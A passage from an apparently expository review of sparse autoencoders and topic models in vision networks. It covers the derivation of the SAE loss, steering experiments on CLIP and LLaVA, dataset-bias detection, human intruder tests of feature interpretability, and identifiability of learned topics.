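1. Group the pushes by topic. They all point the same way, so only their total strength Sₖ matters. Topic k receives about ρθₖ pushes, each with shape α₀ and rate β. When independent Gamma quantities with the same rate are added, their shapes add too. As ρ grows and ρα₀ approaches a fixed number κ, Sₖ approaches a Gamma distribution with shape κθₖ.
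2. Separate the overall strength s from the topics' shares of it. The overall strength has shape κ, and for large κ the shares stay close to the mixture θ. Girrbach and Akata therefore replace the shares with θ and write the embedding as x = W(sθ) + noise. Setting a = sθ turns this into the SAE's decoder, apart from the offset.
3. Find the most probable weights for a given embedding, which means minimising the negative logarithm of their probability. Gaussian noise with variance σ² contributes ‖x − Wa‖²/2σ². With κ = 1, the density of s is proportional to e^(−βs), which contributes βs. With all the Dirichlet values equal to 1, every mixture is equally likely and contributes only a constant.

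Because θ adds up to one, s is the sum of the weights. The quantity to minimise is therefore

‖x − Wa‖²/2σ² + β‖a‖₁

Multiplying by 2σ² gives the SAE loss with λ = 2σ²β. A larger penalty corresponds to noisier embeddings or to weaker topics.

This argument has a gap because step 2 requires a large κ, but step 3 sets it to 1. If κ is 1 and two topics each have a weight of 0.5 in the mixture, their shares have a standard deviation of 0.35, so they often end up far from 0.5. Setting κ to the number of topics fixes this. If the overall strength has shape κ and the mixture is drawn uniformly, the resulting weights are independent, each with a density proportional to e^(−βa). Treating these weights as the unknowns gives the same L1 penalty, with κ now in the thousands.

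Any model with Gaussian noise and independent exponential weights leads to a loss of squared error plus an L1 penalty, whether or not it involves topics. So the derivation shows that one can read an SAE as a topic model, but it is not evidence that a network's activations arose in this way. The encoder also only approximates the most probable weights, because it computes them in one step instead of solving the minimisation for each image.

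### Are the assumptions realistic?

**Many small contributions.** Adding up pushes is a reasonable picture of a transformer. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points out that each attention head adds its own output to a token's vector. The limit of infinitely many pushes is less natural. A topic that receives two pushes on average has a 14% chance of receiving none, in which case it is absent. In the limit this chance disappears, so every topic with any weight in the mixture is at least faintly present, whereas a photo normally either contains a dog or doesn't. An SAE outputs exact zeros only because zero is often the single most probable value, not because topics can be absent under the model.

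There is also no settled number of active topics to compare with the assumption. In *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) found 300 to 700 active features per patch in CLIP, compared with 20 to 50 per token in the language model GPT-2. Fel and colleagues allowed only eight per token on DINOv2, a vision transformer trained without labels, and still explained over 88% of the variance. These figures come from different networks and training settings, and they depend on the settings as much as on the images.

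**Concentrated directions.** This is probably the least realistic of the three assumptions for images, since grass can be wet, dry or out of focus. If a topic covers a range of directions, an SAE can represent it only by splitting it into several similar features. Fel and colleagues found signs of this among the 32,000 features they learned from DINOv2. More pairs of features were closely aligned than in a random dictionary, and some pointed in nearly opposite directions, such as those for white and black shirts. They propose that a token combines several mixtures of landmarks, such as "rabbit" among animals and "brown" among colours, which would make a concept a bounded region rather than a line. They say their evidence is compatible with this idea but does not prove it. An SAE may also assign more features to the directions in which activations vary most, which would produce some of the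 same clustering.

**Independent topics.** Visual topics depend on one another in at least two ways. Some tend to occur together, as turtles and beaches do, and some are special cases of others, as dogs are of animals. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) examines how both kinds of dependence affect an SAE.

Suppose "animal" and "dog" are perpendicular directions of length one, and the activation for a dog patch is their sum. A dictionary with these two features reconstructs the activation with weights of 1 and 1, for a total of 2. A dictionary with "animal" and a length-one blend halfway between the two directions needs only a single weight of 1.41. Both reconstructions are exact, but the second has the lower penalty, so training tends to produce an "animal" feature that is active for other animals but not for dogs. This is called feature absorption, and Chanin and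 colleagues report that it gets worse as the dictionary grows. Counting the images where "animal" is active would therefore miss the dogs.

Small dictionaries have a different problem, which Chanin and colleagues call hedging. They trained an SAE with a single feature on artificial data containing two patterns, one of which occurred only with the other. The feature mostly matched the more common pattern but mixed in about a quarter as much of the rarer one, and a stronger L1 penalty did not help. Hedging also occurred when the patterns were merely correlated, although a strong enough penalty prevented it if the correlation was weak and positive. An SAE with enough features for every pattern learned the correlated ones correctly. In the language model Gemma-2-2b, hedging fell sharply as the dictionary grew but was still present with 65,536 features. These experiments did not use images, but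 hedging is caused by the loss, so there is little reason to expect vision SAEs to avoid it.

Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption by requiring the first part of the dictionary to rebuild the vectors on its own, but that part is a small dictionary, so it hedges more. Girrbach and Akata's derivation does not cover this design, but they suggest it may correspond to a hierarchical topic model.

Many recent SAEs, including TopK and BatchTopK SAEs, have no L1 penalty. A TopK SAE keeps the k highest scores for each vector and sets the rest to zero. BatchTopK selects the highest scores across a whole batch, so the number kept can differ between vectors. Girrbach and Akata derive both from the same model without taking the limit of many small contributions. A topic then has some probability of being exactly absent, which suits images better. Finding the most probable set of active topics would require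 comparing every possible set, so the encoder picks a set of fixed size instead.

A fixed number of topics per patch suits images poorly, because a patch of clear sky gets as many topics as a crowded market stall. Joseph and colleagues' SAEs used an L1 penalty, which lets the number vary, and patches near the centre of the picture had more active features than those at the edges. The choice of k also involves a trade-off. In *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025), an SAE with k = 1 explained 31% of the variance in CLIP's activations and one with k = 50 explained 75%, but the features in the k = 1 SAE were more narrowly focused on one kind of image.

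### One vector per image

Girrbach and Akata's image experiments represent each image as a single embedding from the end of SigLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions, rather than as patch vectors from a middle layer. This fits their model well, since each document has one mixture of topics. It also means that if "beach" is active, the SAE's output does not indicate which part of the photo is responsible.

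The embedding may also lack textures and shapes that a middle layer represents, because it is trained to match images to captions. Girrbach and Akata note that image embeddings mostly represent a few foreground objects. They found that SigLIP poorly represented complex themes in Japanese woodblock prints, so they had another model write captions for the prints and derived topics by applying an SAE to embeddings of the captions instead of the images.

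Using patch vectors would give each topic a location, but it would also produce features that are not themes. Three of Fel and colleagues' features were active across the whole dataset and indicated whether a patch was on the left, on the right or at the bottom of the picture. An analyst would also have to combine the patches' weights into a mixture for the image. More importantly, later layers use a middle layer's output, whereas SigLIP's final embedding is only compared with text, so topics found in that embedding reveal little about how a network computes its answer.

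### Themes or handles?

Girrbach and Akata conclude from their derivation that SAE features are themes that combine to explain an embedding, not directions for steering a model. They consider SAEs less suited to steering through single features, which means setting a feature's weight to a chosen value, decoding the result and running the rest of the model on it.

The derivation does not establish this. Changing feature j from aⱼ to a new value v adds (v − aⱼ) times column j of W to the activation vector, and this edit is possible whether or not the column is interpreted as a topic. Its effect depends on the later layers, which the topic model does not include. The conclusion therefore has to rest on experiments. Girrbach and Akata cite failures to steer language models, but the results for vision models are mixed.

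*Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, from the same research group, presents the best case for treating features as handles. The researchers used an SAE to modify the image tokens that CLIP passes to LLaVA, a chatbot that can read images. They gave LLaVA a blank white image and asked for a love poem, and it wrote more about pencils as they raised one feature's weight. When they set other features to negative values, LLaVA left a laptop or some knives out of its description of a photo but still described the other objects.

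The group also tested steering with 1,000 features, one at a time, on the white image and asked for a one-word description. They measured how well each answer matched the images that most activated the feature. A random class name scores 0.185 and a correct one 0.283. Steering raised the average score from 0.212 to 0.259, or from about 28% to 76% of the way between the two. This is a large effect, but the test used the first 1,000 features of a Matryoshka SAE. This design tends to put the most general patterns first, so the other 64,536 features may be harder to steer with.

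In *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues (2025) tested all 65,536 features of a similarly trained SAE. They matched each feature to one of 1,197 concept names and used the strength of the match as the feature's interpretability score. The feature's steerability score was the similarity between that name and LLaVA's one-word answer. They counted above-average scores as high.

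| | Low steerability | High steerability |
|---|---|---|
| Low interpretability | 36.3% | 25.0% |
| High interpretability | 19.9% | 18.8% |

The cut-offs for a high score are averages, so the 18.8% of features that score high on both measures is not an absolute success rate. If the two scores were unrelated, about 17% of features would score high on both, so a feature's interpretability barely predicts how well it steers. A poorly chosen name could lower both scores, but it would not explain the 25% of features that steer well despite low interpretability scores. Kulkarni and colleagues also found no feature for many concepts that a user might want to control. They removed the least useful features and added ones trained on a chosen list of concepts, which raised steerability by 14.5%.

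Joseph and colleagues measured steering by its effect on CLIP's choice among 5,000 words. A feature that moves all the probability to one word scores 1, and one that spreads it evenly over ten words scores 0.1. Of 12,000 features in a late layer, 1,322 scored above 0.1 and about 100 scored close to 1. A similar proportion of the original network's units were steerable, but there are far fewer units than features. In a sample of a quarter of the features and a quarter of the units, steering with features reached about 550 words and steering with units reached about 50.

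They also switched off groups of features to correct mistakes. CLIP may label a photo "tiger" if someone writes that word on it. Switching off 495 features that responded to written words raised accuracy on one set of such photos from 54% to 79% and lowered accuracy on ordinary photos by 0.7 percentage points. The same approach helped less with backgrounds. For photos of birds on unusual backgrounds, accuracy on the worst-performing group rose only from 22.4% to 24.6%, or to 36.6% when the researchers accepted some loss on other groups. This control is useful, but it relies on a group of features chosen with the help of labels, not on a single feature with one meaning.

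Chatzoudis, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Interpretability*, amplified all of an image's active features at once. On photos from 100 classes, this raised the accuracy of one version of CLIP from 64.0% to 68.1%. Their own algebra shows that it is weak evidence for handles. Apart from the SAE's reconstruction error, the new vector is

x + α(x − b)

where α sets the strength of the amplification. The individual features cancel out, leaving a push away from the average image. One could do almost the same without an SAE. When they instead selected features using correctly labelled similar images, accuracy reached 85.4%, but steering with CLIP's own vectors reached 84.1%. Most of the gain therefore came from the labels. They conclude that the features most important for rebuilding a vector need not be the most useful for a task.

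Some single features of vision models are handles for steering, which is enough to reject the strong form of Girrbach and Akata's claim, but "theme" still seems the better word for the typical feature. Even successful steering only shows that the later layers can respond to a feature. The experiments often set weights to fixed values such as 100 or 150, and a response to an extreme value doesn't show that the network relies on the feature at ordinary strengths. If concepts are bounded regions, as Fel and colleagues propose, a strong push would move a token into the region and then out the other side.

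### Themes in 30 million images

The dispute matters less for describing a dataset, which requires only themes. Girrbach and Akata trained an SAE on 360 million images and applied it to more than 30 million others from ImageNet and three web collections, CC3M, CC12M and YFCC-15M. They used automatically written captions to associate words with the features, then merged related features into 100 topics. After excluding abstract topics, such as mood or layout, and topics active in over 30% of images, they reported the ten that differed most between collections. In tests on smaller datasets, the method's topics rated well for coherence.

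ImageNet had more plants, animals and containers than the web collections, and considerably fewer images of people interacting. Text and typography were more common in CC3M and especially CC12M. YFCC had many city scenes, and both YFCC and CC3M had many musical performances.

The ImageNet result is easy to believe because ImageNet's creators chose a balanced list of classes with a great many animals. This makes the result a good check on the method but not much of a discovery. The differences among the web collections are more informative, since nobody designed them. The sizes of all these differences need some care, because choosing the ten most variable topics makes the collections look less alike than they are overall. A topic also counts as present even if it is only weakly active, so one merged from many features has more chances to be counted. Merging does help when "animal" and "dog"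 end up in the same topic, because it no longer matters that one is inactive when the other is active.

### Finding bias in a dataset

*ConceptScope* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2025) looks for differences between the classes of one dataset. In ImageNet, about 75% of the photos of leatherback sea turtles show a beach and 15% were taken underwater, so a classifier trained on them might learn to recognise the beach. This is the same problem as the grass behind the rabbits, and ConceptScope is meant to find such cases without anyone listing possible backgrounds.

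Their SAE works on CLIP's patch tokens, so each feature has a location. They average each feature's weights over the patches to get a value for the image. For each class, they sort the features into three groups. Target features are needed to recognise the class, context features are all the others, and bias features are context features that are unusually strong in that class.

To identify the target features, the method covers parts of the photo and uses CLIP to measure how well the visible part matches the class name. Suppose a turtle photo scores 0.28. It scores 0.20 with the shell covered and 0.26 with only the shell visible. The shell's necessity is 0.28/0.20 = 1.40, its sufficiency is 0.26/0.28 = 0.93, and the average of the two is 1.16. If covering the beach makes no difference and the beach alone scores 0.18, its average is 0.82. Features that average well above the others in the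 class count as targets. A context feature counts as a bias if its mean strength in the class is at least one standard deviation above that of the other context features.

Choi and colleagues tested this on datasets with known biases. For each bias, they retrieved the ten test images in which the corresponding feature was strongest and counted how many contained the biased attribute.

| Method | Birds and backgrounds | Faces and hair colour | NICO++, three levels of bias |
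|---|---|---|---|
| ViG-Bias, the best earlier method | 100% | 100% | 60.0%, 66.7%, 65.0% |
| ConceptScope | 100% | 100% | 72.9%, 73.1%, 74.0% |

The first two datasets are too easy to separate the methods. On NICO++, ConceptScope is clearly better, and unlike earlier methods, it does not require training a classifier and studying its mistakes. It also found associations that nobody had annotated. In ImageNet, mannequins often appeared with necklaces, and bridegrooms often appeared in East Asian settings. In SUN397, a scene dataset, ice rinks were linked to New York City.

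ConceptScope found an average of 2.45 bias features per class. These aren't necessarily harmful, because the threshold is relative and even a fairly varied class may have a few features that stand out. The sorting also relies on CLIP to determine what a class requires. Fel and colleagues found that in DINOv2, one of the most important features for many classes is active everywhere except on the object, yet disappears when the object is removed. A map of such a feature looks like a background. If CLIP has similar features, ConceptScope could report them as background biases even though they signal that the object is present.

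Choi and colleagues then tested whether the biases affect trained networks. They divided ImageNet's test photos by whether the target and bias features were stronger or weaker than the class's training average, and compared the accuracy of 34 classifiers across these groups.

| Target features | Bias features | Rank by accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Strong | 1 |
| Strong | Weak | 2 |
| Weak | Strong | 3 |
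| Weak | Weak | 4 |

In a collection of sketches, too, classifiers tended to do worse when the usual context was missing, but weak target features hurt their performance more. This gives a way to search an existing test set for images that lack the usual context, such as turtles without beaches. As with the grass, the missing background may not have caused the errors. Removing the beach feature from the activations would test this more directly, if that feature is one of the minority that can be used to control the model's output.

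## Testing whether a topic means anything to people

ConceptScope's "beach" feature helps people find bias only if the images that activate it look like beaches to them. Kim, Meister and colleagues point out in *HIVE* that papers often support such claims with a few examples. These examples are weak evidence because whoever picks them already knows what they are supposed to show. An experiment is more convincing if people can give a wrong answer.

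Most of these experiments measure coherence, which is how much people see a topic's examples as belonging together. Coherence is separate from faithfulness and statistical fit, and a coherent topic doesn't need to have a name.

For text topics, being coherent is nearly the same as being easy to name. *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?* (2021) treats coherence as an intangible sense that a set of terms, seen together, lets people recognise an identifiable category. The terms usually suggest a name for the category. Image patches have no words attached, so a visual topic can be much easier to recognise than to name.

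### The intruder test

Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2009) introduced the standard test in *Reading Tea Leaves*. They took a topic's five most probable words and added an intruder, a word that was improbable in that topic but probable in another. The intruder had to be probable in another topic because a word that was rare everywhere might stand out just for being rare. Eight people then saw the six words in random order and picked the one that didn't belong.

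Most people easily identify "apple" as the intruder in "dog, cat, horse, apple, pig, cow". The words in "car, teacher, platypus, agile, blue, Zaire" have no clear connection, so people can only guess, with a one in six chance of being right. A topic's score is the proportion of people who find the intruder.

A score can also fall below chance, which means that one of the topic's own words fits even worse than a word from elsewhere. One topic from *New York Times* articles included "committee", "legislation", "proposal", "republican" and "taxis". Seven of the eight people chose "taxis", even though it was one of the topic's own words.

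Chang and colleagues tested pLSA, LDA and a version of LDA that allows correlated topics. They fitted 50, 100 or 150 topics to 8,447 newspaper articles and to 10,000 Wikipedia articles. The correlated model usually predicted unseen text best, but people found its topics the least coherent. Across all the models, those that predicted better tended to have lower intruder scores.

This result can be hard to interpret because the differences in fit were small. On the newspaper articles, the best model gave each unseen word only about 10% more probability than the worst. Chang and colleagues also suggest that the correlated model's intruders may have been harder to spot, because some would have come from closely related topics. The experiment shows that measuring fit cannot replace asking people, but it does not show that a better fit makes topics less readable.

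A second test examined the mix of topics the model assigned to each document. People saw a document's title and opening alongside four topics, three of them from that mix, and picked the one that didn't belong. They mostly agreed with the model about an article on the Lindy Hop, a dance, but not about the article "Book", which touches on history, science and commerce. A model can therefore assign a coherent topic to documents in ways that people find odd.

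### Patches in place of words

The intruder test can be adapted to images by replacing the most probable words with the patches or crops where a topic is strongest. Yeh and colleagues could check their students' answers against the known shapes in artificial images. Ordinary photos have no list of correct topics, but answers to an intruder test can still be checked because the intruder is always the right answer.

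In the CRAFT study, Fel and colleagues showed people five crops, four from one topic and an intruder from another topic of the same class, and asked them to find the intruder. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. The 36 participants who worked in machine learning found the intruder in 70.2% of trials, and the 37 without that background found it in 61.1%. The topics were clearly more coherent than random groups of crops, even though the intruder came from the same class. But people outside the field, arguably the better test of whether a topic is meaningful, still missed the intruder in nearly 40% of trials.

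Zhang and colleagues tested ICE with a matching task, which is closer to Chang and colleagues' second test. Participants saw a photo with one region highlighted and chose which of five topics the region belonged to. All five topics came from the same class, and five example images illustrated each one. Chance accuracy was again 20%. Zhang and colleagues divided 157 people into nine groups, one for each combination of three methods and three networks, and gave each person 15 test photos.

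| Network and photos | NMF | Clustering | PCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 74.4% | 66.3% | 37.8% |
| Inception-V3, ImageNet | 62.6% | 44.8% | 40.0% |
| ResNet-50, bird species | 81.1% | 78.6% | 57.0% |

PCA had preserved the networks' predictions best, but people found its topics the hardest to match. The best-fitting method was also the least readable in text. NMF's lead over clustering was statistically significant only for Inception-V3. All the scores are probably somewhat high, because Zhang and colleagues excluded anyone who scored below 20% and took each test photo from the 10% that activated its topic most strongly. The exclusion probably helped PCA most, so the true gap between PCA and the other methods may be larger.

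The participants' confidence did not follow their accuracy. On the first network, the PCA group got about half as many matches right as the NMF group but was about equally confident, averaging 78.3% against 77.7%. Kim and colleagues found a similar problem when they tested heatmaps and example-based explanations, but not topics, on nearly 1,000 people. Participants found 60% of the explanations for wrong predictions convincing. When they had to pick the correct prediction from four using only the explanations, they were right about 40% of the time in one task, against 25% for guessing. Asking people whether an explanation makes sense is therefore a poor substitute for testing whether they can use it.

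Zhang and colleagues also measured nameability by asking participants to describe each topic in one or two words. They compared the answers using word vectors, which are lists of numbers that are similar for words with related uses. The average similarity ranged from 0.49 to 0.70, and the three methods differed significantly only on the birds. This measure is crude because "beak" and "wing" probably have similar vectors, so two people who disagree about a bird topic could still appear to agree. Free descriptions are still better than a fixed list of names, which would let people pick the closest option even when nothing fitted.

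A topic that people recognise may still not help them understand the network. Fel and colleagues tested this separately by having people study a classifier's decisions, with or without explanations, and then predict its decisions on new images without an explanation. The table gives the average accuracy over three sessions. Between 22 and 32 people tested each topic-based explanation on each task.

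| Explanation during training | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Red fox or kit fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.6% | 75.2% | 59.9% |
| Heatmaps (Grad-CAM) | 82.5% | 82.6% | 53.7% |
| ACE topics | 71.0% | 78.6% | 47.0% |
| CRAFT topics | 84.8% | 84.6% | 52.8% |
| CRAFT topics, with maps of their location | 94.5% | 86.1% | 52.2% |

The husky-and-wolf classifier had a bias, and CRAFT made its output very easy for people to predict. On the foxes, which Fel and colleagues chose as an example of complex failures, people predicted worse with every explanation in the table than with none. So the topics helped where the network followed a simple rule, which is also where people need the least help.

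### Single units

Before SAEs became common in vision research, many researchers looked for meaning in individual units. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) ran the largest test of whether such units mean anything to people, in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*. Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine that activated it very weakly, then judged which of two new images activated it more. The test covered 767 units from nine networks and had more than 1,900 participants.

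With real photos as the examples, people answered correctly about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That is 60% of the way from chance to a perfect score, close to the 63% for the experts in the CRAFT test, though the tasks differ too much for a finer comparison. Larger networks and larger training sets did not make units easier to interpret, and none of the newer networks did better than GoogLeNet, which was nearly a decade old.

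The choice of examples mattered more than the choice of network. Zimmermann and colleagues also tried synthetic images, optimised to activate a unit as strongly as possible, and these helped people less than real photos did for every network. A unit can therefore seem meaningless because of the images used to represent it.

Such experiments are expensive. Zimmermann and colleagues estimate that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would require more than 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000. An SAE with 65,536 features would cost over nine times as much at the same rate. The expense is a strong reason to test only a sample of features or to find an automatic judge.

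### Features of sparse autoencoders

Parchami-Araghi and colleagues took the first approach. They built SAEs into a classifier whose design lets them trace a feature's activation back to exact pixels. They then asked 38 volunteers to rate how interpretable its features were, from 1 to 5. The sample had 100 features from an early layer and 100 from a late one, plus 60 ordinary channels for comparison. Each question showed the ten images in which the feature or channel was most active.

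The volunteers rated the features well above the channels in both layers. Since there were no wrong answers, the ratings have the weakness that Kim and colleagues describe. The comparison is more reliable than the absolute scores, though, because the volunteers rated both with the same instructions and the same kind of display.

The experiment also compared two displays. Some volunteers saw plain images, while others saw the same images with an extra picture highlighting the pixels responsible. Highlighting raised the ratings of early-layer features by about half a point on average. Two of the largest gains were 3 points for a feature that responded to backgrounds and 2.5 for one that responded to upward-facing curves. Without highlighting, people looking at ten photos of different objects were unlikely to notice that each contained the same small curve.

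However, part of the gain may be an artefact. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues plot the effect of highlighting for features that averaged 2.5 or less without it. Only about four people rated each version, so some of these averages were probably low by chance and would have risen with new raters even without highlighting.

The same team then compared the ratings with an automatic coherence score. To compute it, they used DINOv2 to describe the highlighted region in each image, measured how similar the regions were, and subtracted the similarity expected from random regions. For late-layer features, the score correlated positively with each of the 38 volunteers' ratings, with a correlation above 0.7 for 20 of them. The score is therefore a promising way to screen thousands of features, but it would probably be too low for any pattern that DINOv2 does not represent, even one that people can see.

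Girrbach and Akata used a language model, Phi-4, as the judge throughout. They fitted SAE topics to embeddings of three image collections, CIFAR-100, SUN397 and Food101 (photos of dishes). They used automatically written captions to link the features to words, as in their study of 30 million images. Phi-4 took the intruder test with five of a topic's top 20 words and one intruder. It also rated how related the 20 words were, from 0 to 100. The table compares the SAE topics with the best of eight other topic models on each measure, averaged over the three collections.

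| Number of topics | Intruder accuracy, SAE | Intruder accuracy, best rival | Rating, SAE | Rating, best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 42.6% | 42.3% | 85 | 80 |
| 200 | 38.6% | 34.7% | 86 | 77 |
| 500 | 36.5% | 31.1% | 84 | 74 |

Random guessing would find the intruder about 17% of the time. With 50 topics, the SAE and its best rival were effectively tied, but the SAE's lead grew as the number of topics increased. Phi-4 still missed more than half of the intruders in every case. The test was harder than Chang and colleagues' version because it used any five of a topic's top 20 words rather than the five most probable.

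The two measures can give very different results. With 500 topics, a competing method called NSTM had a rating of 70 but an intruder accuracy of 18.5%, barely above chance. Its topics were also the least varied in the comparison. If two topics are both made up of food words, each may look coherent, but a word from one will not stand out in the other. *When Numbers Tell Half the Story* (2026) proposes a human test of how distinct topics are from one another, noting that none existed. Without such a test, a low intruder score could mean either that a topic is incoherent or that it has a near-duplicate.

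The SAE topics also had an advantage because Girrbach and Akata built them by merging features whose associated words had similar word vectors. The words in a merged topic were therefore likely to be related from the start. This is a sensible way to summarise a dataset, but the scores partly measure the merging step rather than the features.

More importantly, Phi-4 never received any images. According to *LLM Reading Tea Leaves* (2024), researchers had already begun using language models in place of people for both kinds of test on text. Girrbach and Akata cite earlier work that found good agreement between language models and people. That supports using Phi-4 to decide whether words belong together, but it doesn't support the earlier step of turning images into words. A topic could have a coherent list of caption words and a confusing set of images, or the reverse.

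### Topic, display or vocabulary?

A topic may do badly in one of these tests because it means nothing to people. But the experiment may also have displayed it badly, or people may lack the words to describe it.

A topic's patches might all show the white stripe down some dogs' faces, called a "blaze". Parchami-Araghi and colleagues found a feature like this. People who don't know the word might name the topic "forehead", "white fur" or "nose", even though they could easily spot a patch of plain brown fur among the stripes. Their names would disagree because they lack the right word, and learning it would fix the disagreement.

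Other patterns have no word for them. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues included one such example in their instructions and told volunteers to treat it as interpretable because it was visually clear. A test based on captions would probably reject it. Girrbach and Akata say that some SAE features represent things that are hard to put into language, and that these features end up linked to common words instead. The display also causes this problem, because it replaces the images with words. A comparison with annotated parts would fail too, unless someone had annotated that pattern. The remedy is to run the intruder test on patches and ask for names separately. If people find the intruders but can't agree on a name, the topic is worth keeping, with example images in place of a label.

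A topic that mixes two concepts is harder to detect than one might expect. Suppose half of a topic's patches show fish and half show ambulances. A CRAFT-style test draws four of these patches at random and adds an intruder that resembles neither fish nor ambulances.

| The four patches | Probability | Chance of finding the intruder |
|---|---|---|
| All fish or all ambulances | 1/8 | 1 |
| Three of one, one of the other | 1/2 | 1/2 |
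| Two of each | 3/8 | 1, if the judge looks for the image without a partner |

The expected score is 75%, higher than the experts' average of 70.2% in the CRAFT study. Even a judge who guesses whenever there are two of each would score 45%, well above chance. A good intruder score therefore does not rule out a mixture. Asking people to sort 20 patches into groups would reveal it much more reliably.

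A topic that mixes two things is at fault only if the layer distinguishes them. The blended rabbit and bobcat head in the three-channel example was a fault in the topic, because the layer clearly distinguished the two heads. But a late layer may represent fish and ambulances in nearly the same way, and then a topic that mixes them describes the layer correctly. Fitting more topics at the same layer helps tell these cases apart. If the mixture never separates, the network has probably merged the two.

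CRAFT deals with this by returning to an earlier layer and splitting the topic there. In Fel and colleagues' experiment, splitting raised intruder scores from 70.2% to 74.8% for the experts and from 61.1% to 67.0% for the other participants, but only the second increase was statistically significant. Participants also saw a crop that belonged to both a topic and one of its parts, and about 75% of the time they said it fitted the part better. This is weaker evidence, since a narrower group of similar crops will usually look like a closer match. Some apparent mixtures may not need splitting. If the fish and the ambulances both have a horizontal stripe, highlighting it could show people what the images have in common.

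In the last case, a topic's ten best examples agree but its middling ones do not. Zimmermann and colleagues found that this is common for single units. They repeated their test on two networks with less extreme images, keeping the same examples as a guide. Accuracy dropped sharply when the new images came from the 99th percentile of a unit's activations instead of the very top, and it fell further at the 95th and 85th. With synthetic examples, accuracy was close to chance at the 99th percentile, even though only 10,000 of a million images would activate the unit more strongly. A high score on the original test did not reliably predict a smaller drop.

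Zimmermann and colleagues considered whether the harder test was unfair, since the examples would be misleading if a unit responded to one thing at extreme levels and to another at moderate levels. They found that the activations had a single peak and tapered off smoothly, so they expected the unit to behave similarly at both levels. This argument is not conclusive, because a unit that responds strongly to dogs' faces and weakly to any kind of fur could produce an equally smooth curve.

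A topic might behave this way for two reasons. The images that activate it moderately may contain the same pattern in a smaller or fainter form, in which case the display makes the pattern hard to see and highlighting it should help. Or they may contain something else, in which case the name people gave to the top ten images is wrong for most of the topic's activity. One could test this by showing people highlighted examples from the whole range of activations, not just the top.

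Whether a topic's label fits weak matches as well as strong ones matters more for some uses than for others. Yeh and colleagues' method sets low topic scores to zero, so weak matches do not affect its results. But Girrbach and Akata's comparison of 30 million images also counts weak activations. If "live performance" describes only the strongest examples, the count will include many photos that do not show a live performance.

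## Whether another run finds the same topics

Most of the topics in these experiments came from a single fit. A different random seed, which sets the numbers a fit starts from, might have given different topics. *Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a vision network. The second most important topic for "rabbit" in one run had no close counterpart in another, so any name for it would have described the run rather than the network.

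Stability is the degree to which repeated runs agree in practice. Topics are mathematically identifiable if the data and the method's assumptions allow only one possible set, apart from the order and scale of the topics. Neither property guarantees the other. A program that always starts from the same numbers is perfectly stable, even if many other answers fit equally well. A single best answer may also exist that the search rarely reaches. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, describe a likely case of misleading stability. Other researchers had successfully matched features between neighbouring layers of the Gemma 2 language models, but they used sparse autoencoders that Google DeepMind had all trained from the same seed.

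### When only one answer is possible

Without constraints, matrix factorisation never has a unique answer. If A ≈ ZD, then for any invertible matrix Q,

ZD = (ZQ)(Q⁻¹D)

so the topics in Q⁻¹D rebuild the activations exactly as well as those in D. Ruling out negative numbers eliminates many choices of Q but often not all of them, as Fu, Huang and colleagues (2018) explain in *Nonnegative Matrix Factorization for Signal and Data Analytics*.

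Suppose a layer has two channels, and we scale each patch vector so that its values add up to one. Channel 1's share then describes the patch completely. Let this share be 0.2 for grass and 0.7 for fur, and let every patch mix the two, with between 25% and 75% fur. The patches' shares then range from 0.325 to 0.575. Any two topics can rebuild all the patches if one has a share of at most 0.325 and the other at least 0.575. The true values of 0.2 and 0.7 work, but so do 0 and 1, and 0.3 and 0.6.

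If some patches contain only grass and others only fur, the range widens to 0.2–0.7. A method that looks for topics among the patches themselves will choose the two extremes, because no mixture of other patches can produce them. The requirement that each topic has at least one pure patch is called separability, or the anchor condition. Researchers who analyse aerial and satellite images have long relied on the same idea, using "pure pixels" that show a single material. But the condition only helps a method that uses it. Plain NMF could still choose 0 and 1, just as the pooled fit in the three-channel example had a second exact solution although every patch was pure.

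For text, the condition usually concerns words. *Learning Topic Models* (Arora, Ge and Moitra, 2012) assumes that each topic has an anchor word, such as "soccer" for sports, whose probability is at least p in that topic and zero in all others. The expected frequency of "soccer" across documents is then proportional to the weight of the sports topic, and these weights help recover the probabilities of all other words. The assumption is reasonable for a vocabulary of many thousands of words and 50 to 100 topics.

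This assumption is harder to defend for activations. An anchor channel would have to respond to only one topic, and the filters that responded to both fish and ambulances did not. Pure patches are plausible for sky or grass, which can fill most of a receptive field, but less so for a beak, which nearly always has feathers around it. Backgrounds might therefore be easier to identify than parts of objects. Fu and colleagues describe a weaker condition that doesn't require pure patches, but it still requires varied patches including, for each topic, some that lack it entirely.

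### Built-in assumptions

*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proves a more general negative result. In a disentangled representation, each number tracks a single factor behind the images, such as an object's size or colour. The paper shows that there are infinitely many ways to remix independent factors so that every new factor depends on all the old ones, while the distribution of images stays exactly the same.

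For example, if two independent factors follow bell curves of equal width, their sum and difference are also independent and follow bell curves. The images alone can't show whether the factors are "size" and "colour" or "size plus colour" and "size minus colour", so an algorithm needs a built-in assumption to prefer one pair.

Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models on seven simple image datasets, using six methods. The choice of method explained 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores, and the method together with the strength of its regulariser explained 59%. The random seed accounted for the rest. They found no reliable way to recognise a good run without labels. Fitting topics to an existing classifier also requires assumptions, but the percentages may not apply there because these models learned their representations from scratch.

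In *When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?*, Leemann, Kirchhof and colleagues (2022) worked out which assumptions are sufficient to identify concepts in an already trained network. They assume that known factors generated the images and that each factor corresponds to a direction in the layer.

| Method | Further conditions for recovering the factors |
|---|---|
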